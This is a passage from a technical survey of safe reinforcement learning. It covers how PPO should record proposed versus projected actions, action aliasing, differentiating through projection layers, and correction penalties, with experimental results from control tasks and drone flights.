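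The mixed ratio appears when a program computes the log-probability of u at sampling time and then overwrites the stored action with a. The proposal lies 0.7 from the old mean and the executed action 0.1, so the ratio is exp([0.7² − 0.1²]/0.5) = exp(0.96) ≈ 2.61 before the policy has changed. Every corrected action in the example has a positive advantage of about 0.25, so a clipping range of 0.2 zeroes the sample's gradient whenever the ratio exceeds 1.2. This happens for all proposals above 1.22, about 62% of the corrected ones, before the first gradient step. If an executed action is worse than average, clipping does not limit a ratio above 1, so a ratio of 2.61 makes the sample's gradient 2.61 times as large.

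Using a in both places is a harder mistake to notice because every ratio correctly starts at 1, but the ratio can then move in the wrong direction. If the mean moves from 0.9 to 1.5, the probability of executing 1.0 doubles from 0.42 to 0.84, while the normal density at 1.0 falls to 0.62 times its old value. The density measures how readily the policy proposes 1.0, which has little to do with how often the system executes it.

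The gradient is wrong as well. If the mean rises slightly, every safe proposal earns correspondingly more, while corrected proposals still earn exactly 1. The true gradient with respect to the mean is therefore the probability that the layer leaves the proposal alone, 0.58. Scoring u gives this value on average. Scoring a, with the mean reward of 0.747 as the baseline, gives

E[ (a − 0.9)(a − 0.747) ] / 0.25 = Var(a)/0.25 = 0.106/0.25 ≈ 0.42.

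The first equality holds because a − 0.747 averages zero, so any other constant in place of 0.9 would give the same result. The same calculation for the standard deviation gives a true gradient of −0.39, but −0.64 when the program scores a. The policy's mean would rise too slowly, and its exploration would shrink about 1.6 times as fast as it should.

These figures assume a perfect critic. The score of u averages zero, but the score of a averages (0.747 − 0.9)/0.25 = −0.61, so any error in the baseline biases the gradient when a is recorded. With a baseline of 0, which an untrained critic might give, the expected gradient for the mean becomes −0.03, and the policy moves away from the higher reward. Normalising the advantages removes an error shared by the whole batch, but not errors that differ between states.

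The error grows when the mean lies well outside the safe set and the standard deviation is small. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly every proposal leads to the executed action 1.0. The score of that action is (1 − 2)/0.01 = −100, while the score of a typical proposal is about 10 in size. If the mean rises from 2 to 2.01, the ratio for the executed action drops to 0.37, while the correct ratio for a proposal one standard deviation above the original mean is 1.10.

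### Using the total probability of a correction

The executed action 1.0 does have a meaningful probability, namely the 0.421 that the policy proposes anything above 1. Fujita and Maeda use this probability to build a gradient estimate with less noise. All corrected proposals in the example have the same consequences, so their individual scores only add random variation. Let p be the probability of a correction. Then

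∫ π(u | s) ∇log π(u | s) du = ∇ ∫ π(u | s) du = ∇p = p ∇log p,

with all integrals taken over u ≥ 1. The scores of the corrected proposals therefore average ∇log p, and the program can use this average for each of them. In the example it is 1.86, whereas the ordinary score is 2.0 for a proposal of 1.4 and 2.8 for one of 1.6. In PPO, the program replaces log π(u | s) with log p for corrected actions, under both the old and the new policy. With the mean at 1.0 the ratio is 0.5/0.421 ≈ 1.19, which is the average of the correct ratios over all corrected proposals.

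Fujita and Maeda prove that the estimate has the same expected value as the ordinary one and never has a higher variance. The variance is strictly lower when the score varies outside the limits, as it does for a normal distribution. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to a wider class of distributions and strengthens the variance guarantee.

The gain depends heavily on the critic. In the running example, the variance of a single-sample gradient for the mean falls by 28% with no baseline, but by only 4% with an exact baseline. The second reduction is small because the corrected samples have small advantages and most of the noise comes from safe proposals far below the limit.

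The method also changes which samples PPO clips. With the mean at 1.0, the ordinary ratio exceeds 1.2 for proposals above 1.41, which are about 37% of the corrected ones, so they add nothing to the gradient. With the total probability, every corrected sample has a ratio of 1.19 and still contributes to the gradient.

Fujita and Maeda tested the method with PPO on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 random seeds each. After a million steps, the area under the learning curve was significantly larger on seven tasks. In longer runs of ten million steps, it was 17% larger for a walking humanoid but 3% smaller for a humanoid standing up, a difference that fell just short of their significance threshold. The tests involved only fixed actuator limits, so they are indirect evidence about safety layers whose limits change with the state.

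Those limits also make the calculation easy because each action component has its own range and the policy samples the components independently. The program can therefore handle each component separately with the cumulative normal distribution. A general projection requires integrating the policy's probability density over all proposals that lead to the same executed action. For a single slanted linear limit, these proposals lie on a ray perpendicular to the boundary, and the integral along it still has a simple formula for a Gaussian policy.

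Corners are harder. With the limits a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2 and a₂ ≥ 0.5, the projection sends every proposal in a wedge of the plane to the corner (1, 0.5), so the program would have to integrate a normal density over that wedge and differentiate the result for every minibatch. With more action components and more active constraints, the wedge becomes a higher-dimensional cone, and the integral generally has no closed formula.

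A program can still use the method for part of the correction. If it clips proposals to the actuator ranges before projecting them, the consequences of u depend only on the clipped action, and Fujita and Maeda's proof covers the clipping stage. The proof does not cover rewards that depend directly on u, such as a correction penalty. For those, they apply the ordinary score to the immediate reward and the averaged score to later rewards. PPO usually combines both into one advantage, so this would require separate estimates for immediate and later rewards. Using the ordinary score for u is the better default because it needs none of these adjustments.

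### Evidence on stored actions, and the off-policy exception

Krasowski and colleagues compared storing u with storing a. They trained five algorithms, with ten random seeds each, to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They call the version that stores u "naive" and the version that stores a "safe action". The results below are for continuous actions with a projection, measured after training. Returns closer to zero are better.

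| Algorithm and task | Return, storing u | Return, storing a | Steps corrected, storing u | Steps corrected, storing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pendulum | −0.06 | −1.14 | 0% | 76% |
| PPO, quadrotor | −0.31 | −0.44 | 47% | 68% |
| TD3, pendulum | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| TD3, quadrotor | −0.25 | −0.21 | 26% | 28% |

TD3 is an off-policy method, so it can learn from actions that other policies chose. For PPO, storing *a* was worse on both tasks, and on the pendulum the resulting policy depended on the safety layer at three out of four steps. The quadrotor difference is less certain because the returns with *u* had a standard deviation of 0.10. Both tasks also reward staying near an equilibrium well inside the safe set, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks whose best action lies on the limit.

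Krasowski and colleagues also averaged the quadrotor training curves over all five algorithms. Storing a appeared to help in that average when projection was used, but the average obscures the result for PPO. They recommend storing a only with off-policy methods, and they leave open whether the gradient needs a further correction for the layer in practice. Proposition 2 implies that PPO with u in the buffer needs no such correction for its gradient to be unbiased.

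Off-policy methods such as TD3 can store a because they train a critic Q(s, a) to predict the return after a particular action. A record of s, a, the reward and the next state is a correct observation of the original system, whether the policy or the filter chose a. The update contains no score or importance ratio for a, so the density of a under the policy does not matter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the filter in this case as an expert whose actions the agent can learn from.

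The critic's training target still has to match the choice of recorded action. If the buffer holds u, the critic learns the value of proposals in the filtered environment, and its target uses the next proposal, Q(s′, u′). If the buffer holds a, the critic learns only about safe actions, and Markgraf and colleagues note that the program must also project the next action in the target, giving Q(s′, P(s′, u′)). Without that step, the target would use values for unsafe actions that never occur in the data. In the running example, no stored action exceeds 1, so the critic would have to extrapolate a value for 1.4.

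Even with a correct critic, Gros and colleagues warn against choosing the action with the highest Q and then projecting it. Suppose Q = −(a₁ − 2)² − 10(a₂ − 1)² and the limit is a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2. The unrestricted maximum is at (2, 1), and its projection is (1.6, 0.2), where Q = −6.56. The best safe action is about (0.57, 0.71), where Q is about −2.86. The projected action is worse because the projection does not account for the tenfold weight on a₂ in Q. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend maximising Q over the safe set directly. PPO with u in the buffer does not need this change, because its gradient is estimated from the reward after the correction and can move the policy towards proposing (0.57, 0.71) itself.

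## What the projection hides from the gradient, and whether to differentiate through it

Recording the proposed action makes PPO's gradient estimate correct on average, but the gradient can still be too small to learn from. When the layer corrects nearly every proposal, the random error of the estimate can be hundreds of times larger than the gradient. The policy then stops improving even though the code has no bugs.

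### Many proposals, one executed action

A projection moves an unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set along a line perpendicular to that boundary, so every unsafe proposal on that line ends at the same point. With the limit a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2, the perpendicular direction is (1, 2), and the proposals (2, 1), (2.6, 2.2) and (11.6, 20.2) all become (1.6, 0.2). Because all three have the same consequences, the policy can't learn from any amount of data which was closest to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

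Their general statement uses the normal cone, which at a boundary point b of a convex safe set contains every direction n that satisfies nᵀ(a − b) ≤ 0 for all safe actions a. Every unsafe proposal of the form b + ζn, with ζ > 0, projects to b. On a straight edge the cone is a single ray, so the projection loses only the distance from the edge, and moving the proposal parallel to the edge still moves the executed action by the same amount. At the corner (1, 0.5) in the earlier two-limit example, the cone is the wedge between the directions (1, 2) and (0, −1), and a proposal inside it can move a little in any direction without changing the executed action.

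### How the signal fades

In the running example, the expected gradient for the mean equals the probability that the layer leaves a proposed action unchanged. The table shows how fast this probability falls as the mean moves past the limit of 1, with the standard deviation fixed at 0.5. The last column gives the number of samples needed to bring the standard error of the gradient estimate down to the size of the gradient itself, assuming a perfect critic.

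| Mean | Proposals corrected | Expected gradient | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 0.58 | 3 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.02 | 96 |
| 3 | 99.997% | 0.00003 | 66,000 |

At a mean of 3, about one proposal in 31,600 is safe, and 94% of batches of 2,048 samples contain no safe proposals. Every reward in such a batch is exactly 1, so all advantages are equal and normalisation turns them into zeros.

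When the same loss of signal occurs across many different states, the advantages vary because the critic's errors differ from state to state. Normalisation scales these errors to a standard deviation of 1, just as it would scale real differences, so the updates keep their usual size but point in random directions. A gradient norm in the usual range therefore doesn't rule out the problem.

This does little harm in the running example, because a policy with a mean of 3 already executes the best safe action, 1.0, nearly every time. It does more harm if the reward is minus the executed action. The gradients then have the same size but the opposite sign, so the mean should decrease from 3, but the gradient there is only −0.00003. A policy can reach that mean even if doing so never increased its reward, because the network shares parameters between states, and an update that raises the mean in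 one state can push it over the limit in another.

Narrower exploration makes it even harder for the mean to return. With the original reward, the gradient for the standard deviation is −0.054 at a mean of 2, so the standard deviation shrinks. Once it has halved to 0.25, the gradient for the mean has dropped from 0.02 to 0.00003.

Many PPO programs add an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness that keeps the policy exploring. The entropy of a normal distribution is log σ plus a constant, so a bonus with coefficient β adds β/σ to the gradient for the standard deviation and nothing to the gradient for the mean. The bonus can help the mean recover only indirectly, by widening the distribution until some proposals are safe again. With β = 0.01 and the mean held at 3, the standard deviation grows from 0.5 to about 0.77, where the gradients from the bonus and the reward balance. About 0.45%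 of proposals are then safe, and the gradient for the mean is roughly 140 times larger than before.

Whether this helps depends on the reward. If the reward favours lower actions, the recovered signal brings the mean back. With the original reward, it pushes the mean further out. A policy further out can widen its distribution with almost no loss of reward, because the entropy bonus depends on the randomness of the proposed actions, not the executed ones.

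### Equal optima and a flat critic

Aliasing does not lower the return that a policy could reach. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible value is the same whether the layer belongs to the environment or to the policy. Any policy over proposals executes some distribution of safe actions. Conversely, any policy that chooses only safe actions also works in the filtered environment, because the layer leaves its actions unchanged. The theorem covers all policies, though, and does not establish whether training finds a good one.

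A second result is that aliased proposals have equal action values, advantages and generalised advantage estimates, because they lead to the same reward and next state. A critic Q(s, u) that has learned the filtered environment perfectly is therefore flat in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This matters most for methods such as TD3, which improve a deterministic policy by following the slope of Q.

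To illustrate how projection affects the gradient, Markgraf and colleagues fixed one state of a quadrotor task, trained a critic on random actions and took 50 gradient steps on the action. Without a safety layer, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. With the layer in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action whose projection was not the best safe action. A less accurate critic can give better results here, because its errors may create a slope where the true function is flat.

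PPO's critic predicts V(s), which doesn't depend on the action, so the flatness appears in the advantages instead. The effect can be severe in A2C, which has the same kind of critic and also samples its actions. On a pendulum task, trained A2C policies triggered about 170 corrections per episode and averaged a return of −177, while TD3 triggered almost none and reached −11.5. Penalizing corrections raised A2C's return considerably, which supports aliasing as the explanation.

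### The Jacobian of the projection

The other design makes the layer the last stage of the policy and sends gradients through it. This requires the Jacobian D = ∂a/∂u, the matrix that describes how the executed action responds to small changes in the proposal. For a safe proposal it is the identity matrix I. For a proposal that breaks one linear limit gᵀa ≤ b, the projection is

a = u − g(gᵀu − b)/‖g‖², so D = I − ggᵀ/‖g‖².

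The Jacobian D maps g to g − g = 0 and leaves any vector perpendicular to g unchanged, so it removes exactly the direction that aliasing hides.

With g = (1, 2), the matrix D has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2). For the earlier value function Q = −(a₁ − 2)² − 10(a₂ − 1)², suppose the policy proposes (2, 1) and the layer corrects it to (1.6, 0.2). The gradient of Q at the corrected action is (0.8, 16). Multiplying it by D gives (−5.76, 2.88), which points along the limit towards the best safe action, (0.57, 0.71).

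Leaving D out can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a parameter θ raises both components of the proposal equally, so that u = (2 + θ, 1 + θ). Without D, the gradient for θ is 0.8 + 16 = 16.8, and θ rises. With D, it is −5.76 + 2.88 = −2.88, and θ falls. The negative gradient is correct because the layer turns this proposal into (1.6 + 0.4θ, 0.2 − 0.2θ), and raising θ moves that action away from the optimum. Gros and colleagues show that leaving D out generally biases the gradient of a deterministic policy.

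If several linear limits hold with equality, stack their gradients as the rows of a matrix G. Solving for the multipliers as before gives

D = I − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G.

Each independent active limit removes one more direction. At the corner (1, 0.5), two limits remove both directions, so D is zero and the gradient vanishes. When the action has only one component, a single active limit is enough to make the gradient vanish.

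Proposition 1 of Gros and colleagues also covers curved limits. Let the columns of N be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the active constraints. Then

D = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ,

where H is the identity plus the curvature of the active constraints, weighted by their multipliers. For linear limits H = I, and D = NNᵀ is the same matrix as above. A curved boundary also weakens the signal in the directions that survive. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal lies 3 units from its centre, a small sideways movement of the proposal moves the executed action only a third as far.

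For some layers, the derivative has further terms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes a shield that linearizes a learned safety function around the proposal before projecting. This makes g change with u, so the exact derivative includes second derivatives of the safety function.

### Why PPO gains nothing from it

Differentiating through the layer does not bring back what the projection hides. Write a Gaussian proposal as u = μ + σz, where z is standard normal noise. Raising μ shifts every proposal by the same amount, so the gradient for the mean in a one-step problem has two equivalent forms:

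E[ ∇log π(u | s) · r(s, a) ] = E[ D ∇r(s, a) ].

PPO estimates the left side from rewards. A program can instead estimate the right side by differentiating through the layer, but it also needs the slope of the reward with respect to the executed action. In the running example that slope is 1, and D is 1 for safe proposals and 0 for corrected ones, so the average is again 0.58, 0.02 or 0.00003. This estimate is less noisy, but not by enough to matter. At a mean of 2 it needs 43 samples instead of 96, and at a mean of 3 it needs about 31,600 instead of 66,000.

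PPO has no such slope anyway, because it observes rewards as plain numbers and its critic does not take an action as input. The remaining version formally makes the layer part of the policy but still computes the score for u, so its updates are identical to those in the filtered environment.

For PPO, this identity depends on the importance ratio. If the layer belongs to the policy, the ratio should compare densities of the executed action. Under the smooth approximation of the projection, each density is that of u times a factor that does not depend on θ. The factor cancels, leaving the same ratio as in the filtered environment. The identity fails if only one of the two versions uses the total probability of a correction, because PPO then clips different samples. Both versions must also use the distribution of u for any entropy bonus or early-stopping rule based on policy change. Under these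 conditions, PPO learns the same policy wherever the layer is placed in the code, and a wrapper around the environment is simpler.

### Deterministic policies

For deterministic policies the two designs do differ, and Markgraf and colleagues compared them using TD3. They trained seven policies per task and tested each on ten random seeds. The returns below come from versions without any remedy for aliasing.

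| Task | Return, layer in the environment | Return, gradient through the layer | Computing time, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | 3.6 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 | 12.3 |

Differentiating through the projection helped slightly on the simplest task and hurt on the other three, where several runs failed to converge. Results varied widely between runs, but the overall pattern fits the theory. The projection's Jacobian always removes the perpendicular component of the gradient, while a learned critic is only approximately flat in that direction. With an added loss term to discourage aliasing, the differentiated version matched or outperformed the undifferentiated one.

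Yun and colleagues got a more favourable result when they trained a quadrotor policy end to end through their projection. When they trained without the layer and added it afterwards, the flights were just as safe but tracked the reference path 41–45% less accurately. This supports having the layer present during training, but it does not isolate the effect of differentiating through it, which would require a third policy trained with the layer as part of the environment. When they removed the layer from the policy trained end to end, safety fell from 100% to 0%. The reference path deliberately leaves the safe set, and the reward gave the policy no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions.

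### Moving the mean before sampling

In PPO, gradients can pass through a safety layer if it comes before the sampling step. The network outputs a nominal action, the first safety layer moves it towards the safe set, and the result becomes the mean of the Gaussian. The policy samples u from this Gaussian, and a second safety layer projects u before execution. The first layer is part of the policy, so the density of u depends on θ through it, and the importance ratio is still computed from the density of u.

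The exact projection would not work for the first layer because it would block the gradient. In the running example, it would map every nominal action above 1 to a mean of exactly 1. Half of the proposals would then be safe, but the gradient would be zero because the mean would no longer depend on the network's output.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a softened version that minimises

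½‖x − m‖² + ½κ · (sum of squared violations at x),

where m is the nominal action and x the resulting mean. For one active limit, scaled so that ‖g‖ = 1, the map shrinks the perpendicular part of any change by a factor of 1/(1 + κ) and leaves the rest alone. With κ = 4 in the running example, a nominal action of 3 gives a mean of 1.4. About 21% of proposals are then safe, and the gradient for the nominal action is 0.21/5 ≈ 0.04. Without the map it would be 0.00003. A larger κ brings the mean closer to the limit but passes on less of the gradient.

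Li and colleagues tested the method with a multi-agent algorithm related to PPO, in nine scenarios where three simulated robots carry an object together. An exact safety layer alone cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps, but also lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. Adding the softened map during training brought the success rate back to 67.7% and reduced the share of nominal actions that broke a constraint from 24.2% to 12.4%. The deployed policy, which runs without the map, kept part of the improvement, with a violation rate of 21% compared with 29% for the policy trained without the map. The experiments did not include a correction penalty or an exactly projected mean, so they don't show whether the softened map is better than those simpler options.

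### Differentiable simulators

Differentiating the layer is unavoidable when the learning algorithm computes its gradient by backpropagation through the simulator. Such a simulator supplies the derivatives of the reward and the next state with respect to the executed action. The chain rule then gives, for one step,

∂r/∂u = ( ∂r/∂a + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂a ) D.

Without D, the policy would receive credit for changes that the layer cancels.

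In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Walter, Markgraf and colleagues tested this with SHAC, an algorithm that backpropagates through short stretches of simulation and uses a critic to estimate the return after each stretch. They compared it with PPO, for which the safety layer was part of the environment. They ran each combination with ten random seeds and tuned all settings without a safety layer. The averages exclude runs that never converged. The last column shows how many such runs there were when training with the projection.

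| Task and algorithm | Return without a layer | Return with projection | Steps to converge with projection | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, SHAC | −8 | −8 | 23,360 | 2 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −596 | −10 | 80,240 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, SHAC | −157 | −333 | 45,683 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, PPO | −1,710 | −402 | 118,720 | 0 |
| Battery and heat pump, SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | 366,960 | 0 |
| Battery and heat pump, PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | 661,577 | 3 |

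SHAC needed fewer steps on every task, but the projection removed much of its advantage on the quadrotor. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the gradient's missing perpendicular component, since the best actions in that task are mostly safe and the policy has to move inward to find them. They explain the failed pendulum runs the same way. The pendulum has one torque, so a corrected action passes back no gradient. The pendulum evidence is thin, because one of the ten runs without a safety layer also failed. SHAC was far worse than PPO on the battery task, with or without the projection, probably because noise in the environment degraded its gradients.

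PPO did better with the projection than without it, especially on the two balancing tasks. In those tasks, the safe set surrounds the target state, so the projection keeps the system where the reward is high and PPO collects more useful data. This benefit can outweigh the lost gradient signal, so the projection does not always cause the collapse seen with A2C on a pendulum.

Over 10,000 pendulum steps, the projection also made SHAC 5.1 times slower and PPO 4.5 times slower than they were without it. PPO never differentiates the projection, so most of its extra time was spent solving the optimisation problem, which a closed-form correction would avoid.

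## Penalising corrections in the reward or the loss

With projection, the policy gets no information about how far a proposed action lies outside the safe set, but the program can compute that distance from the proposed and executed actions. An engineer can therefore penalise large corrections through the reward, an extra loss on the policy's mean, or a separate critic that predicts future corrections.

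### Three places for the penalty

The most common remedy subtracts the squared correction from the reward before PPO computes its advantages:

r_w(s, u) = r(s, a) − w‖u − a‖², with a = P(s, u).

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the proposals (2, 1), (2.6, 2.2) and (11.6, 20.2) all became (1.6, 0.2) and received the same reward. The penalty now lowers their rewards by 0.8w, 5w and 500w. Its gradient with respect to u is 2w(u − a), which points along the perpendicular direction that the projection removes. The penalised reward still depends only on s and u, so PPO can optimise it like any other reward. The objective becomes the expected return minus w times the expected discounted sum of squared corrections.

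In principle, penalising corrections leaves the best achievable return unchanged. Any policy that triggers corrections can be replaced by one that proposes the corrected actions directly, which produces the same behaviour without the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also argue that an optimal policy never proposes an action that needs correcting, but they add that training may not find such a policy. A Gaussian policy cannot represent one exactly, because it can always sample actions outside a bounded safe set.

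The argument also depends on the layer being active. If a penalty alone enforces the limit, a finite weight leaves a bias, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) shows for squared-distance penalties. In the running example without a layer, the action that maximises u − w(u − 1)² is 1 + 1/(2w). With w = 10, the action is 1.05, which is still above the limit.

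A loss on the policy's mean leaves the reward alone. The program projects the mean μ(s) and adds

w‖μ(s) − P(s, μ(s))‖²

to the PPO loss. For a convex safe set, the gradient with respect to μ is 2w(μ − P(s, μ)), so there is no need to differentiate the projection, and the gradient has no noise from sampled actions. It stops at the boundary because a safe mean is its own projection, which makes both the loss and its gradient zero. If the best action lies deeper inside the safe set, the reward has to move the mean the rest of the way.

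This loss also ignores corrections that an action leads to at later steps. If a car accelerates 60 m from the wall and the layer has to correct it at 41 m, a reward penalty lowers the advantage of accelerating at 60 m, while a loss on the mean applies only at 41 m.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* adds a variant of the loss penalty to PPO, which pulls the mean towards the corrected sample, P(s, u). If P(s, u) is held constant, the average gradient is 2w(μ − E[a]) = 2wE[u − a]. The reward penalty has the same gradient for the mean in a one-step problem, so holding the target constant also pushes the mean past the boundary into the safe set. The paper instead backpropagates through the layer. With u = μ + σz in the running example, the gradient becomes 2w(μ − 1) times the probability of a correction, which pulls the mean to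 1 from either side. The paper's main experiments do not isolate the effect of this loss.

Markgraf and colleagues propose the separate critic for designs that differentiate through the layer. A reward penalty cannot repair those designs, because the Jacobian still removes the perpendicular part of the gradient. Their extra network Q_pen(s, u) takes the proposed action as input and learns to predict the discounted sum of future penalties from the target

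w‖u − a‖² + γQ_pen(s′, u′).

The policy update subtracts the gradient of Q_pen with respect to u, and this term bypasses the projection. Like a reward penalty, this term accounts for later corrections and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

In PPO, using a separate penalty critic optimises the same objective as subtracting the penalty from the reward. Advantages are linear in the rewards, so the advantage of the penalised reward equals the task advantage minus w times the penalty advantage, where w is the penalty weight. Separate critics are still useful if w changes during training, because w only scales the penalty advantage and neither critic has to relearn its predictions when w changes.

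### The weight in the running example

The penalty restores a usable signal. At a mean of 3, the reward alone gave a gradient of 0.00003, and it took about 66,000 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. A squared penalty with w = 1 adds −4.0 to the gradient, which reduces the number of samples needed to two or three.

The mean settles where the reward and the penalty push equally hard. With a reward penalty, this happens when

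P(u ≤ 1) = 2w E[max(u − 1, 0)].

With a loss on the mean, the right-hand side is 2w max(μ − 1, 0). The table gives the solutions for a fixed standard deviation of 0.5.

| Remedy | w | Mean | Proposals corrected | Average executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 0.1 | 1.58 | 88% | 0.97 |
| Reward penalty | 1 | 1.05 | 54% | 0.83 |
| Reward penalty | 10 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.46 |
| Loss on the mean | 0.1 | 1.59 | 88% | 0.97 |
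| Loss on the mean | 1 | 1.18 | 64% | 0.88 |
| Loss on the mean | 10 | 1.02 | 52% | 0.81 |

Raising w from 1 to 10 in the reward penalty nearly halves the average executed action, because the policy stays further from the limit to keep its random samples from crossing it. The loss on the mean does not depend on those samples, so it lowers reward much less, but the layer still corrects about half of the proposed actions.

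The drop in reward comes from exploration noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a reward penalty with w = 10 leaves the mean at 0.98 and the average executed action at 0.95. As the standard deviation approaches zero, the mean approaches 1 for every positive w. A weight that is much too large early in training can therefore be harmless later, unless an entropy bonus keeps the noise high.

A large penalty weight also shrinks the policy's noise. For the original policy, with mean 0.9, the gradient with respect to the standard deviation is −0.39 without a penalty and −4.6 with w = 10. The policy may then stop exploring before it has found good actions. A loss on the mean does not directly affect the standard deviation.

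### Squared, constant and bounded penalties

The shape of the penalty determines how much signal remains far from the safe set. The table gives each penalty's contribution to the gradient with respect to the mean when the mean is 3. Each penalty has a weight of 1, and d is the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

| Penalty for a corrected proposal | Gradient at a mean of 3 |
|---|---|
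| Constant, 1 | −0.0003 |
| Distance, d | −1.0 |
| Squared distance, d² | −4.0 |
| Bounded, 1 − exp(−d²/0.5²) | −0.015 |

A constant penalty hardly helps, because nearly every proposed action triggers it and is penalised by the same amount. The squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions gives the strongest signal, but a few extreme samples can dominate the batch and the critic's training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several forms and got their best results with the squared distance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the unsquared distance instead.

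*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the bounded form with PPO so that the penalty cannot overwhelm the task reward. It adds a second term proportional to how far the proposal violates the barrier condition. This term preserves the signal for distant proposals, but it leaves the total penalty with no lower bound.

A safety layer with slack needs a further penalty term. With the linear slack penalty described earlier and a slack weight of 1, the layer turns a proposal of 3 into 2 and a proposal of 5 into 4. Both corrections are 1, so both incur the same correction penalty, although the second action exceeds the limit by three times as much. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, therefore also penalise the largest slack. In their tests, the correction penalty produced most of the improvement, a penalty on the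 violated condition helped further, and the slack term added little.

### PPO on a simulated and a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for PPO. They changed its training by correcting every action with a predictive filter, including the squared-correction penalty in the reward, and starting each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

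The main task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, around a figure-eight in five seconds. The policy set four rotor thrusts 50 times a second and earned a reward of up to 1 per step for staying near the path, so the maximum return was 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking was unsafe. Each setting was trained with five random seeds and tested from 100 safe starting states. The baselines trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty for each step that violated a constraint.

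| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, penalty 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Baseline, penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| Baseline, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Baseline, penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
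| All three changes, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| All three changes, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| All three changes, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The clearest gain is in safety during training. The few remaining violations arose because the filter used slack variables. With the filter on, no tested policy violated a constraint. The best weight is less clear from the returns. The standard deviations are about 14, so the 4-point lead of w = 1 over the best baseline could be due to chance. Returns barely change between w = 0.1 and w = 10 and are lower at w = 100.

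Jerkiness here measures how fast the control inputs change. A common cause is chattering, an oscillation that starts when the policy repeatedly drives the system towards a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it. Raising w from 0.1 to 100 cut jerkiness by about two-thirds. Training with the strongest violation penalty and no filter gave nearly the same smoothness, so smooth control does not require a correction penalty. During testing, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also had the filter compare two planned actions, instead of one, with the actions the policy would take, which reduced chattering in all versions.

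Safe resets markedly improved convergence and the final return, because training no longer used samples on situations the policy could not recover from. Combining the resets with filtering almost eliminated violations during training.

The filter made each training step about five times slower. Training with all three changes needed 2.5 times fewer steps than plain training to pass a return of 200, so it still took about twice as long in this fast simulator. In the more detailed simulator used for the real drone, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step, so a similar reduction in steps would shorten training.

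For the real flights, they trained in simulation with varied dynamics and added noise, then flew the drone five times for each setting. The drone had to complete two figure-eights in 15 seconds, and the maximum possible return was 375.

| Training | Return in flight | Jerkiness in flight | Violations in simulated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, penalty 0 | 263.5 | 237 | 47.7% |
| Baseline, penalty 1 | 311.7 | 144 | 14.3% |
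| All three changes, w = 0.1 | 314.2 | 235 | 11.9% |
| All three changes, w = 1 | 316.1 | 200 | 6.3% |
| All three changes, w = 10 | 305.5 | 154 | 2.7% |

The three changes raised the return by up to 20% over the unpenalised baseline, but by only 1.4% over the penalised one, which also flew more smoothly. The flights do not demonstrate a strict safety guarantee, because the filter assumed a model error bound of 0.052, which was set after excluding outliers, and the largest error in the recorded data was 0.127.

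### When the filter is switched off

With a small weight, the policy learns to rely on the filter. At w = 1, switching the filter off cut the simulated drone's return from 214 to 31. At w = 10, switching it off left the average return unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, so returns were much lower for some policies or starting states. All the policies violated constraints without the filter, including those trained with w = 100.

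Yang and colleagues found the same dependence in a two-dimensional navigation task with 1,000 random test environments. A PPO policy trained with a filter but no penalty succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter and 38.7% without it. When the penalty was added to training, the rates were 99.0% with the filter and 92.7% without it. A policy trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9% without a filter, so the penalty accounted for most of the policy's ability to work without one. The filter mainly helped by preventing unsafe actions during training.

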